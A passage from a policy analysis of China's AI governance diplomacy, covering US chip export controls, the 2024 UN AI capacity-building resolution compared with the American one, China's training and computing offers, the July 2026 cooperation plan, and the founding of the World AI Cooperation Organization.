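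But this does not show that Washington should let Nvidia sell its best chips to Chinese companies. China has regulators, laboratories and some of the world's strongest AI developers. Its diplomats cite the needs of poor countries to argue for access that would also benefit China, a rich competitor of the United States. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists on Xi's speech, Johanna Costigan writes that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained. A ministry also needs far less computing power to test a model than the company needed to train it.

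In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that while Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers in Beijing saw the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build applications, as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she writes, official rhetoric takes the problem more seriously. If she is right, a government may begin to care about the dangers of advanced AI only when its own companies can build it, which would help China's case. However, Chinese companies got that far with American controls in force, so her account does not show that lifting the controls was necessary. Greater capability may also create the very dangers that a government then begins to take seriously.

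A better Chinese reply comes from Yao's team, which argues that export controls and technology alliances narrow the choices of small and medium-sized third countries and make cross-border cooperation more expensive. The November 2026 licensing rule for Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and others partly supports this argument, because a government in one of those countries might have to wait for American permission to equip a data centre that has no Chinese customers.

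### Development as a right

Xi restated the 2023 Initiative's equal right in different terms in his 2026 speech. He called AI the product of humanity's shared wisdom and said that the world must avoid a "new historical injustice". He had opened the speech with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he was presumably referring to the countries that gained little from earlier industrial revolutions.

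Zhang Dongdong, a lecturer at Dalian Maritime University, linked this idea to security in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024). Zhang contrasts a Western outlook that seeks "absolute security" (绝对安全) with a Chinese one that seeks "universal security" (普遍安全) and common development. In Chinese diplomacy, absolute security usually means complete safety for one state at the expense of others. From this point of view, an export control that protects Americans by weakening everyone else only shifts insecurity onto other people, without making the world safer.

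A right to develop AI can mean that other states must not interfere or that they must help. An American company that refuses to sell a chip violates only a right to help, and few governments believe they owe a rival their best technology. China's complaint is more persuasive where American rules block sales between foreign companies, as they can with chips made in Taiwan. The factory's use of American tools or designs gives Washington a legal basis for these rules, but a Chinese diplomat can still call them interference between a willing seller and a willing buyer.

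Even if countries have a right to build advanced AI, it does not follow that technology barriers make AI less safe, because a country could exercise that right and make the world more dangerous. Zhang's concept of universal security links access to safety only if the states that gain access also accept limits on how they use the technology. The 2023 Initiative takes a small step toward such limits by calling on all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent in military uses of AI.

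### Trust, and controls aimed at armies

Suppose engineers at a Chinese company discover that their new model can help a novice break into a power grid, and that their usual tests missed it. A warning would let American companies check their own models for the same flaw. It would also reveal to American officials how capable the Chinese model is, and perhaps which chips trained it. If those officials might tighten controls or blacklist the company, the engineers' managers have good reason to keep quiet. This is the strongest argument that denying China technology harms safety, because it relies on incentives rather than resentment. Yao's team argues more generally that rivalry over chips and standards weakens the supply of global public goods, which are benefits, such as shared safety knowledge, that every country can use.

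American officials can answer that their controls target military use and do not stop researchers from exchanging test methods. The controls also did not prevent the September 2026 agreement on an incident channel. These points only partly address the Chinese worry, because agreeing to open a channel is easy, and the managers in the example would still have to decide whether to send embarrassing information through it.

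China answers the military justification by accusing the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. It argues that if Washington feared only China's army, it could ban sales to the army and its suppliers. The chip rules instead set performance limits that apply to every buyer in China, including hospitals and universities. American officials want broad rules because a chip sold to a university can end up with a weapons designer, and the United States has little ability to check. A narrower rule would probably need inspections inside Chinese data centres, which Beijing would have to permit.

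The charge therefore carries little weight when Washington blacklists a company that makes missiles, but it carries more when a rule automatically covers a listed company's subsidiaries, whatever they produce, as the September 2025 rule did.

Yao's team also recommends that governments accept their differences over development and draw clear red lines on security. This advice is in tension with the claim that trust must come first, because governments that followed it could agree on what no AI system should be allowed to do without first settling the argument about chips.

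### Who writes the safety rules?

Safety regulation can protect the companies that are already ahead. If every advanced model had to pass months of testing at an accredited laboratory, a large American developer could absorb the cost, but a newcomer in Brazil or Vietnam might not. If all the accredited laboratories were in the leading countries, laboratory staff there would also see competitors' models early. Yao's team warns that developing countries may remain data suppliers, customers and followers of rules that others write. Jiang (2026), in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, argues that AI should not become a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries. Jiang Tianjiao belongs to Yao's team at Fudan, so the two texts are not independent.

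The danger is real in principle, but the Fudan team's own survey suggests that it was not pressing by mid-2026. The survey describes Western governments as having moved away from safety. International summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 concentrated on innovation and investment, and Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. The title of President Trump's January 2025 executive order promised to remove "barriers" to American leadership, meaning domestic regulation. The rules that held Chinese companies back came from export law, which Washington did not write as AI safety standards.

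Developing countries have also gained some say through the UN. The General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts from different regions, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. China supported both in the Action Plan. But Beijing has also founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and critics apply the Chinese argument to it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks it is partly a way to push developing countries towards Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes in it. Costigan doubts that Beijing would put equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. She finds it hard to imagine China supporting, for example, the developers in Taiwan who are building a language model on local data to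 reduce dependence on Chinese models.

### China's own barriers

China restricts technology exports too. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence. Its export licensing for rare earths has since affected manufacturers around the world. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes media reports that Beijing may also limit access to Chinese open-source AI models. She cannot tell whether officials are worried about dangerous AI or about losing know-how to foreigners. Schaefer adds that Chinese companies have a commercial reason to close their models, because training them is expensive and it is harder to earn money from a model that is given away.

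Arcesati also notes that *kekong*, the "controllable" in Xi's "secure and controllable", can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. If an official means the last of these, the standard for safe AI becomes a reason to keep out foreign products. China would then be putting up a technology barrier in the name of safety, as it accuses Washington of doing.

China also has an industrial motive. According to Yao's team, the country's current five-year plan promotes models, chips, cloud services and applications as a single system. Chinese companies would benefit from buying American chips until domestic manufacturers catch up, and could then stop buying them. Schaefer sees the worldwide popularity of Chinese open-source models as a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on its technology.

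Yao's team replies that cooperation should give developing countries their own capabilities rather than a new dependency. One of its examples is Malaysia, where a local company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. The example supports both sides. Malaysians could keep running an open model they had already downloaded even if relations with Beijing soured, whereas they could not count on keeping access to a service rented from an American company. But they would still depend on a supplier for replacement chips.

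China's argument can be correct even if it is self-interested, and American officials also stand to gain from the controls they defend. China's Commerce Ministry usually says that its own export controls follow international practice and that it approves compliant applications for civilian use. American officials say much the same about theirs. If both governments mean it, neither objects to export controls as such, and they disagree about which technologies are sensitive enough to restrict. The Action Plan's term "non-sensitive" leaves that question open. China could make its safety argument more credible by proposing a definition that also applied to its own exports, perhaps starting with the tools a foreign health ministry would need to test a Chinese model.

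## The 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity building

China could choose the wording of its 2023 Initiative, but it needed other governments to accept the wording of a United Nations resolution. In the spring of 2024, Chinese diplomats proposed a General Assembly resolution that combined help for developing countries with criticism of sanctions. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024, with the United States as a co-sponsor. The adopted text kept the help for developing countries but dropped the open criticism of sanctions.

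### From the first draft to adoption

China's proposal followed an American one. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, had sought Chinese support for a resolution on safe AI since December 2023, and American diplomats accepted comments on the text from 120 countries, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/265 without a vote in March 2024, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China joined the sponsors at the last minute, according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

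China's UN mission announced its own resolution in May. A spokeswoman said it would complement other countries' initiatives and help developing countries benefit from AI, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. The draft then in circulation was more combative. In *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*, written for the development news service Devex, Lynch (2024) reports that it expressed "deep concern" about unilateral coercive measures. It called on countries to refrain from economic, financial or trade measures that could hinder AI innovation, and on technology companies to respect the sovereignty and laws of the states where they sell their products. It did not mention human rights. China was also trying to add a sentence against unilateral coercive measures to the Global Digital Compact, a separate UN declaration on digital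 technology.

American and European diplomats objected to the draft in closed negotiations in mid-May, the same week that US and Chinese officials met in Geneva. Lynch writes that they called it unbalanced because it neglected human rights, and that the Americans made clear they would oppose any language challenging their right to impose sanctions. China had hoped for a vote that month, but the talks continued into June. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports four rounds of consultations with member states, as well as bilateral exchanges.

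On 25 June China submitted a final draft with 27 other sponsors, all from Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean. They included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all under heavy American sanctions. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has the same wording as the adopted resolution, so negotiations over the text had finished by then. The number of sponsors eventually grew to 143. The General Assembly's catalogue entry, which cites the official record of the meeting, lists the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Russia and Ukraine among them, but not India or Mexico. China Daily called the United States a "last-minute addition", so China and the United States had each joined the other's resolution at the end.

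The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means no member state objected when the chair asked. Xinhua confused sponsors with votes when it reported that over 140 countries were "saying yes". Adoption without a vote commits governments less than a recorded vote in favor, because a state that dislikes part of a text can stay silent.

The UN's press summary of the meeting, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, includes only one speech on the resolution, by China's ambassador, Fu Cong. He spoke about poverty, the digital divide and poor internet connections, and said that AI systems should help to protect human rights, which his government's May draft did not mention. The summary records no complaint about sanctions.

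Fu made that complaint to reporters afterwards, having first thanked the United States for its positive role. He attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The next day Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission, said that negotiators had shaped the resolution to further the approach Washington had set out in March.

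China probably could have passed a harsher text, because the countries that vote every year against unilateral coercive measures could have carried a similar clause on AI over American opposition. China gave up the clause and gained American and European sponsors, and it could then present itself as a builder of consensus. In negotiation theory terms, it saved a deal by removing an issue. This choice fits poorly with the explanation that China links these subjects on principle, since a government acting on principle would have pressed the point where it had the votes. Coalition leadership explains it better, although the sanctioned countries among the first sponsors lost a clause they presumably wanted.

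### What the resolution asks of governments

A General Assembly resolution opens with a preamble that gives reasons and background, followed by numbered paragraphs that contain the requests. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can generally only recommend action to states, so a state can ignore its advice on AI without breaking the law. The Security Council, by contrast, can make decisions that states must carry out. The Assembly does have authority over the UN's own budget and staff, and its resolutions can influence governments by giving their diplomats agreed language to quote later.

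Paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly resolution "encourages" member states, especially developed ones, to do more for developing countries. It lists training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories, AI capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Paragraph 2 encourages more financing but sets no amount. "Encourages" is about as weak as UN language gets, and the resolution also describes the laboratories and centres as "voluntary".

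"Mutually agreed terms" is a standard UN phrase that protects the owner of a technology. If Kenya's health ministry wanted an American company's model for reading X-rays, the company could ask for any price or refuse, and neither it nor the US government would go against paragraph 5. The preamble adds that countries should enjoy equal opportunities in AI "while respecting intellectual property rights". The resolution therefore supports technology access in general without giving anyone a claim to a particular chip or model.

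Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems at every stage from design to retirement. This is the closest the numbered paragraphs come to China's complaint about barriers. A rule that lets Nvidia sell a chip in France but not in China treats buyers differently. On the day of adoption, Fu invoked the clause against the US restrictions, saying they did not foster an inclusive business environment. China Daily quotes him urging Washington to lift them, and Arab News reports his argument that the investment rule would be divisive for AI governance.

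American diplomats could accept paragraph 6 because it leaves "non-discriminatory" undefined. Trade lawyers usually judge discrimination by whether a rule treats similar cases the same way, and the US government would argue that a buyer with possible links to China's army is not similar to a buyer in France. American companies also complain about discrimination in China, where regulators have kept out many foreign online services. In addition, the paragraph assigns the task to "the international community" rather than to any particular government.

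The resolution's preamble excludes the development and use of AI for military purposes, as the American resolution had done. Military use is the main reason Washington gives for its chip controls. A diplomat who challenged those controls under the resolution would therefore be applying a civilian non-discrimination rule to a restriction that the Americans defend on military grounds.

China also got less than it wanted on the UN's role. The May draft would have given the UN a central part in shaping a "broadly agreed" cooperation framework for AI capacity building. Paragraph 13 of the adopted text calls only for "voluntary and transparent" frameworks, and paragraph 12 supports a central UN role in "international development cooperation", a role the UN had long claimed. Fu nevertheless told reporters that China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. In *China-led resolution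 on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, a South China Morning Post report, Razdan quotes Fu's warning that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody.

### How much of it concerns safety

The preamble states that AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and explains these words with qualities such as reliable, explainable and ethical. It also recognises that the improper or malicious design and use of AI could pose "potential risks and challenges". Paragraph 1 sets out the aim of harnessing AI's benefits while minimising its risks. Paragraph 7 encourages governments to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI when they expand its use, and to counter racism and other bias in AI systems.

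No paragraph of the resolution calls for governments to test models before release, report incidents or prepare for an AI system that its developers cannot control. The resolution also does not mention cyberattacks or call for "robust frameworks" against misuse and cyberattacks. Correa (2024) mistakenly credits it with that call in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, published by the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries.

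The resolution connects safety with capacity building only loosely. The phrase "minimizing its risks" appears in the same sentence as capacity building, but paragraph 5 specifies no subjects for training or joint research, though it could have named safety testing. The 2025 Action Plan did add mutual recognition of safety assessments.

In paragraph 15, the resolution's only firm instruction, the General Assembly asks the UN Secretary-General to report on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in building AI capacity. The report, with recommendations, was requested for the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025. The Secretary-General had to produce it "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. The request does not mention risk, although a lack of people who can test AI systems would count as a challenge.

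### The clause about international law

The preamble notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. It does not identify these actions, and the wording is broad enough to cover cyberattacks on data centres or the theft of trade secrets. Given the drafting history, it most likely refers to sanctions.

In 2015 every UN member, including the United States, accepted the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the UN's main development plan. It urges states to refrain from "unilateral economic, financial or trade measures" that are not in accordance with international law and the UN Charter and that hold back development. China's draft of May 2024, as quoted by Lynch, used the same phrase about economic, financial or trade measures. The adopted clause omits that phrase but still refers to accordance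 with international law and the Charter. This suggests that negotiators deleted the reference to such measures and kept the legal qualification attached to it, though this is an inference from the wording because the negotiations took place behind closed doors.

A Chinese diplomat could easily argue that the preamble's concern applies to American chip controls. Beijing holds that only the Security Council may impose sanctions, so it regards American sanctions as inconsistent with the Charter. The preamble's concern would then cover chip controls if Beijing counts them as sanctions. Fu did not make this argument in his reported remarks. He called the American investment rule a sanction but based his criticism on paragraph 6. Neither ABC News nor Bloomberg News mentions the clause about international law, and Correa does not discuss it.

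The United States could accept the clause because it considers its own controls lawful. No general rule of international law obliges a country to sell its technology to another, and trade agreements contain exceptions for national security. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. An American lawyer could therefore agree with the clause that unlawful acts harm AI development but deny that it concerns chips. The United States could even apply the clause to the hacking it alleges China has carried out.

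This vague wording lets each government explain the resolution differently at home, but it also limits how either can use the text. If China cited the clause against a new export control, the United States would reply that the control was legal, and the resolution creates no court or committee to settle the dispute.

The clause also follows a wider habit in not mentioning the United States. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, finds that China's statements on AI at the UN largely avoid the language of rivalry with Washington and leave out surveillance practices and enforcement. Fu's press conference is an exception to the first finding, which suggests that an analysis of formal UN statements can miss the complaint when it is made elsewhere.

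### Comparison with the American resolution

The American and Chinese resolutions both resolve, in their first numbered paragraph, to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries. The second numbered paragraph of the American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is about promoting safe AI, while that of the Chinese resolution encourages governments to include capacity building in their national development plans.

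| Subject | American resolution, 78/265 | Chinese resolution, 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Accidents, malicious actors, discrimination, false information and others | "Potential risks and challenges", racism and bias |
| Safety measures | Testing before release, incident reporting, risk monitoring, labels for AI-generated content | Weighing the risks of open-source AI; countering bias |
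| Technology transfer | Calls for it "urgently", on mutually agreed terms | Encourages it, on mutually agreed terms |
| Computing power | Help for developing countries to use "data and compute resources" | Access to "infrastructure", without naming computing power |
| Human rights | Asks states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Asks states to respect human rights |
| Business | An "enabling ecosystem" for innovation | A "non-discriminatory business environment" |
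| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The American text is far more detailed on safety. Paragraph 6 encourages governments to promote testing AI systems for weaknesses and risks before anyone uses them. It also recommends ways for users and outsiders to report weaknesses, misuse and incidents afterwards. These are recommendations, but a ministry could turn several of them into working rules. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that this resolution too creates no rules and starts no process towards a treaty.

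Surprisingly, the American text is at least as generous on technology as the Chinese one. It "calls upon" states to help developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, while the Chinese text only encourages them to increase it. The American text also mentions computing power, which the Chinese text never does, although American controls on it are central to China's grievance. The omission may have helped make the Chinese resolution acceptable to Washington. It may also reflect the needs of the countries China was addressing, many of which were still short of electricity, internet connections and trained staff.

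Besides the opening, China reused most of the American resolution's definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the requirement of full respect for human rights. It dropped the words "privacy preserving" from the definition, and the Chinese resolution does not mention privacy at all. The preamble reaffirms the American resolution (78/265), so China did not ask governments to retreat from its safety recommendations.

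It is harder to say what the United States took from China in drafting its March 2024 resolution. Axios reports that developing countries secured language about the threat to jobs and about electricity and broadband as conditions of fair access. Capacity building also appeared in China's 2023 Initiative, but developing countries have asked for it in UN negotiations for decades, so its inclusion does not prove Chinese influence. When Lynch asked the State Department about China's draft, a spokesperson replied that the March resolution had already addressed capacity building and the digital divide. Both governments were competing for developing countries' support, which moved each text towards what those countries wanted.

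### The UN track to 2026

The UN's later AI bodies did not come directly from the Chinese resolution. Paragraph 14 of the resolution only mentions the forthcoming Global Digital Compact and the forthcoming final report of an expert advisory body that the Secretary-General had set up in 2023. The advisory body then proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments committed to both in the Compact in September 2024, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The General Assembly approved the details by consensus in August 2025, after months of negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica.

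The panel has the clearer task on risk. Its 40 experts assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact, according to a United Nations press summary. Their work could help governments agree on facts about dangerous capabilities before they negotiate rules. The panel has no power to inspect a company or demand access to a model, so its assessments depend on published research and whatever developers choose to share.

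The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, has a broader agenda. CSIS quotes the three goals UN Secretary-General António Guterres set for it: to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy; to make countries' rules work together and reduce barriers; and to encourage open innovation. The last two resemble China's requests in the Action Plan, but in Guterres's list "reducing barriers" refers to differences between national regulations. A Chinese delegate could still raise export controls under that goal, and an American delegate could use it to object to European AI law.

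The UN has handled funding for capacity building separately. In the Compact, member states asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing, and in February 2026 he proposed a global fund with a target of $3 billion to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. His proposal goes further than the Chinese resolution, which did not specify a fund or an amount. But contributions would be voluntary, and the countries best able to pay also have the most say over who may buy advanced chips.

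American policy changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the Biden administration sponsored both AI resolutions while resisting new UN bodies to govern AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris that the Trump administration might prefer to move away from multilateral governance. In August 2025 the administration did not force a vote on the panel and the Dialogue, although at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment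 of the panel's members, which the Assembly approved by a large majority.

Washington objected to international bodies having authority over AI, regardless of China's complaints about chips, so linkage does not explain the American retreat. The retreat made the UN more useful to Beijing, which could support the new bodies while giving up little, and its main rival was outside the majority.

### Whether the resolution reduced risk

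The only clear duty the resolution created was for the Secretary-General to write a report. Bloomberg News called the text "largely symbolic", which is nearly right for AI safety, since the resolution doesn't require any government to test, disclose or restrict anything.

Symbolic agreement can still matter if it makes later cooperation easier. Chinese and American diplomats negotiated two texts within four months, while their officials were arguing about chip controls in Geneva. Each side compromised on wording, and both governments endorsed a shared description of trustworthy AI. Agreement was easy partly because it required neither side to change its behaviour, and it did not soon lead to more bilateral talks on risk.

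The resolution could affect risk in practice only through the training and other help it encourages. China has since used the resolution as a basis for workshops and for a Group of Friends, an informal circle of UN missions that supports AI capacity building. But the resolution does not specify what the training should cover. Under paragraph 5, a course on safety testing and a demonstration of a company's cloud service would both count as capacity building.

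## What China offers developing countries

The 2024 resolution encouraged governments to train people and share technology, but it did not specify who should teach what or who should pay. China's offers since then include courses, models, computing services and, in July 2026, a new international organisation in Shanghai. These offers give other governments a practical reason to support China's wider agenda. Whether they also reduce AI risk depends largely on how much they help recipients test and regulate the systems they use.

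### Training courses and the Group of Friends

China held its first workshop on AI capacity building in Shanghai in early September 2024, for participants from more than 30 countries. Later that month, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan sets out five aims, covering infrastructure, industrial uses, education, data and safety, and ten actions that China would take. The easiest of these actions to check is a promise to hold ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

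In December 2024 China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at UN headquarters. Representatives of more than 80 countries came to its first meeting. The group has no treaty and no power to bind its members, so joining commits a government to little. The group gives China a regular occasion to brief the diplomats who backed its resolution and to invite their colleagues to courses.

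China has launched more of these courses this year for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries, according to an essay by a Fudan University research fellow published by the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation. The researcher argues that training helps these countries move from importing technology to developing their own. Because this is a Chinese academic's description of a Chinese programme, a list of participants or an account from one of them would be better evidence.

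President Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 that China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get about 37, or seven or eight a year. That could help a small regulator considerably, but it would not be enough to staff an industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi also promised centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather. The report appeared the same day, so it is evidence that Xi made these promises but not that China kept them.

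Xi's pledge does not divide the 5,000 places by subject or course length. A place on a month-long course teaching health officials to test a diagnostic model counts the same as a place at a short seminar on building applications with a Chinese company's software. The weather tool could save lives in a flood, but that is a benefit of using AI and would not make AI safer.

### Open models and rented computing power

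Companies supply much of what China has to offer. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, economist Alicia García Herrero of the bank Natixis explains that Chinese companies can win users in poorer countries with cheap models that are nearly as good as the expensive closed models from American companies. But she doubts that the Chinese developers will earn enough this way to keep competing. A country that relies on a steady supply of free models has reason to worry about the developers' finances.

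A free model still needs computers to run on. Huawei sells cloud services from data centres in South Africa, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, among other places, and Alibaba does so in several Southeast Asian countries. Both companies charge for these services, but Chinese officials tend to present such sales and development assistance as a single contribution. The Gansu provincial government's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good*, for example, cites AI clinics in Saudi Arabia and self-driving technology in Singapore's logistics industry shortly before it mentions Xi's training places. Both countries are wealthy, so the examples, if accurate, are evidence of demand for Chinese AI but little evidence of help for governments that cannot afford it.

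### The cooperation plan of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Unlike the 2025 Action Plan, which called on all countries to act, it is closer to a programme for China's own ministries. The business news outlet Yicai published the short Chinese text in full.

| Area | Main measures | Safety content |
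|---|---|---|
| Data | Cross-border data flows; shared datasets in many languages | Data flows should be secure |
| Computing power | Connected facilities; computing services for developing countries; infrastructure run on clean energy | None |
| Open source | Joint communities; shared models, algorithms and tools | Joint safety guidelines |
| Applications | Industrial platforms; AI in health, farming, education and government | Orderly use of AI agents |
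| Talent | Joint training; professional certificates; public AI literacy | None |
| Rules and standards | International standards; coordination of governance rules | Depends on the standard |
| Safety governance | Threat information; emergency response; research on interpretability; shared best practices | All of it |
| AI for good | Ethics guidelines; action against bias; AI for science | Principle that AI should be controllable and trustworthy |

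The plan promises to provide developing countries with *puhui* (普惠) computing services. The word suggests something affordable and widely available, though not necessarily free. The plan gives no price, quantity, budget or rule for who would get priority if demand exceeded supply. It also offers a service rather than chips, so users would lose access if the provider ended the arrangement. Even so, Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, regards these services as a key focus of the plan, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026).

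The open-source measures are more specific. China would encourage the sharing of general-purpose models, basic algorithms and software components, and would support countries that adapt open models to local needs. It would also work with others on a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source AI. Such guidelines could matter a great deal because developers cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. The plan does not specify what the guidelines would require before release.

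Four of the document's 23 sentences, or roughly one-sixth, concern safety. Three of these belong to the area on safety governance, and the fourth mentions the open-source guidelines. Another three sentences deal with rules and standards, which could be about dangerous systems or just about making products compatible. One sentence covers emergency response. None mentions testing a model or assessing its risks.

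That omission is surprising because the 2025 Action Plan, as posted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for a system of risk testing and evaluation, and for platforms where countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. The 2026 plan includes neither. The 2025 plan also proposed sharing information about AI safety risks, whereas the 2026 plan refers to information about cybersecurity threats (*wangluo anquan weixie*, 网络安全威胁). The new wording would cover a warning that hackers are attacking a data centre, but it might not cover a warning that a model had deceived its testers.

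The plan may be too short to repeat everything in its predecessor, but a programme for developing countries would have been the natural place to offer help with testing.

Alongside the plan, the commission published ten case studies of international AI cooperation, the third such collection in three years, China Daily reported. The commission chose the cases itself, so they can show what kinds of projects China favours but not how often such projects succeed.

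### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as a list of tasks for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), although the plan never names WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, when he also offered to share China's advances with developing countries, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. President Vladimir Putin endorsed the idea in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. No country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

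Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Fudan University (2026) reported that another seven countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July. By November there were 38 founding members.

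SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a project representing Europe's standards bodies in China, lists WAICO's 37 members as of August. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa and Ethiopia, as well as five countries under Western sanctions: Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Myanmar. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Singapore and Saudi Arabia were not members. The 2024 resolution had 143 sponsors, nearly four times as many, but sponsoring a resolution is free, while WAICO's members will have to pay annual contributions.

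#### Legal status

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it (Magliveras 2026). China's legislature approved it in November, making China the first of the 38 countries to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it on or shortly before 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported.

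It is less clear whether WAICO legally existed by the end of that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree. It may have confused the two, since the agreement needs a third ratification and Klerk.ru does not name a third country. The members met in Beijing before this was clear, and Iranian officials attended what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit.

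Magliveras worries about the low threshold because an organisation with three members could hold a valid meeting with two of them, which would make it little more than a bilateral arrangement. The voting rules look more reasonable at full size. The Council, the decision-making body, needs two-thirds of members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough if only 26 members attended and all of them voted. China would have no veto in such a vote, so its influence would come from hosting the Secretariat and supplying much of what the other members want.

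#### Tasks, money and safety

According to Magliveras's summary, the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to all, to create an open and "non-discriminatory" environment for its development, to narrow the gap in access, and to address risks while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Safety is part of the organisation's mandate, but only for civilian AI. The term "non-discriminatory" also appears in the 2024 resolution, in a paragraph that China's ambassador used to argue against American restrictions on the day the resolution was adopted.

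The agreement gives WAICO six functions: to match supply with demand among its members; support capacity building; coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards; encourage joint research and open-source work; promote global governance in line with UN processes; and cooperate with other international organisations. None specifically concerns testing models or responding to incidents, but the Council could take up either under rules and standards, or set up a subsidiary body to do so.

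The matching function makes WAICO partly a marketplace. A member that needs software for crop forecasts could describe the problem, and another member's company could offer a product. WAICO may also accept donations from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the donations do not distort its aims, and it may earn revenue from cooperative projects. A cloud company could therefore help fund the organisation that introduces it to customers. Whether that affects WAICO's advice on safety would depend on how strictly the Council applies the rule against donations that distort its aims.

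WAICO could set rules as well as serve as a marketplace. Magliveras thinks it might adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without negotiating another treaty, which the UN's new AI bodies cannot do. WAICO could then present its rules in UN debates as the agreed position of dozens of states. But members can leave on a year's notice, and those that joined for training and computing power might resist expensive safety duties.

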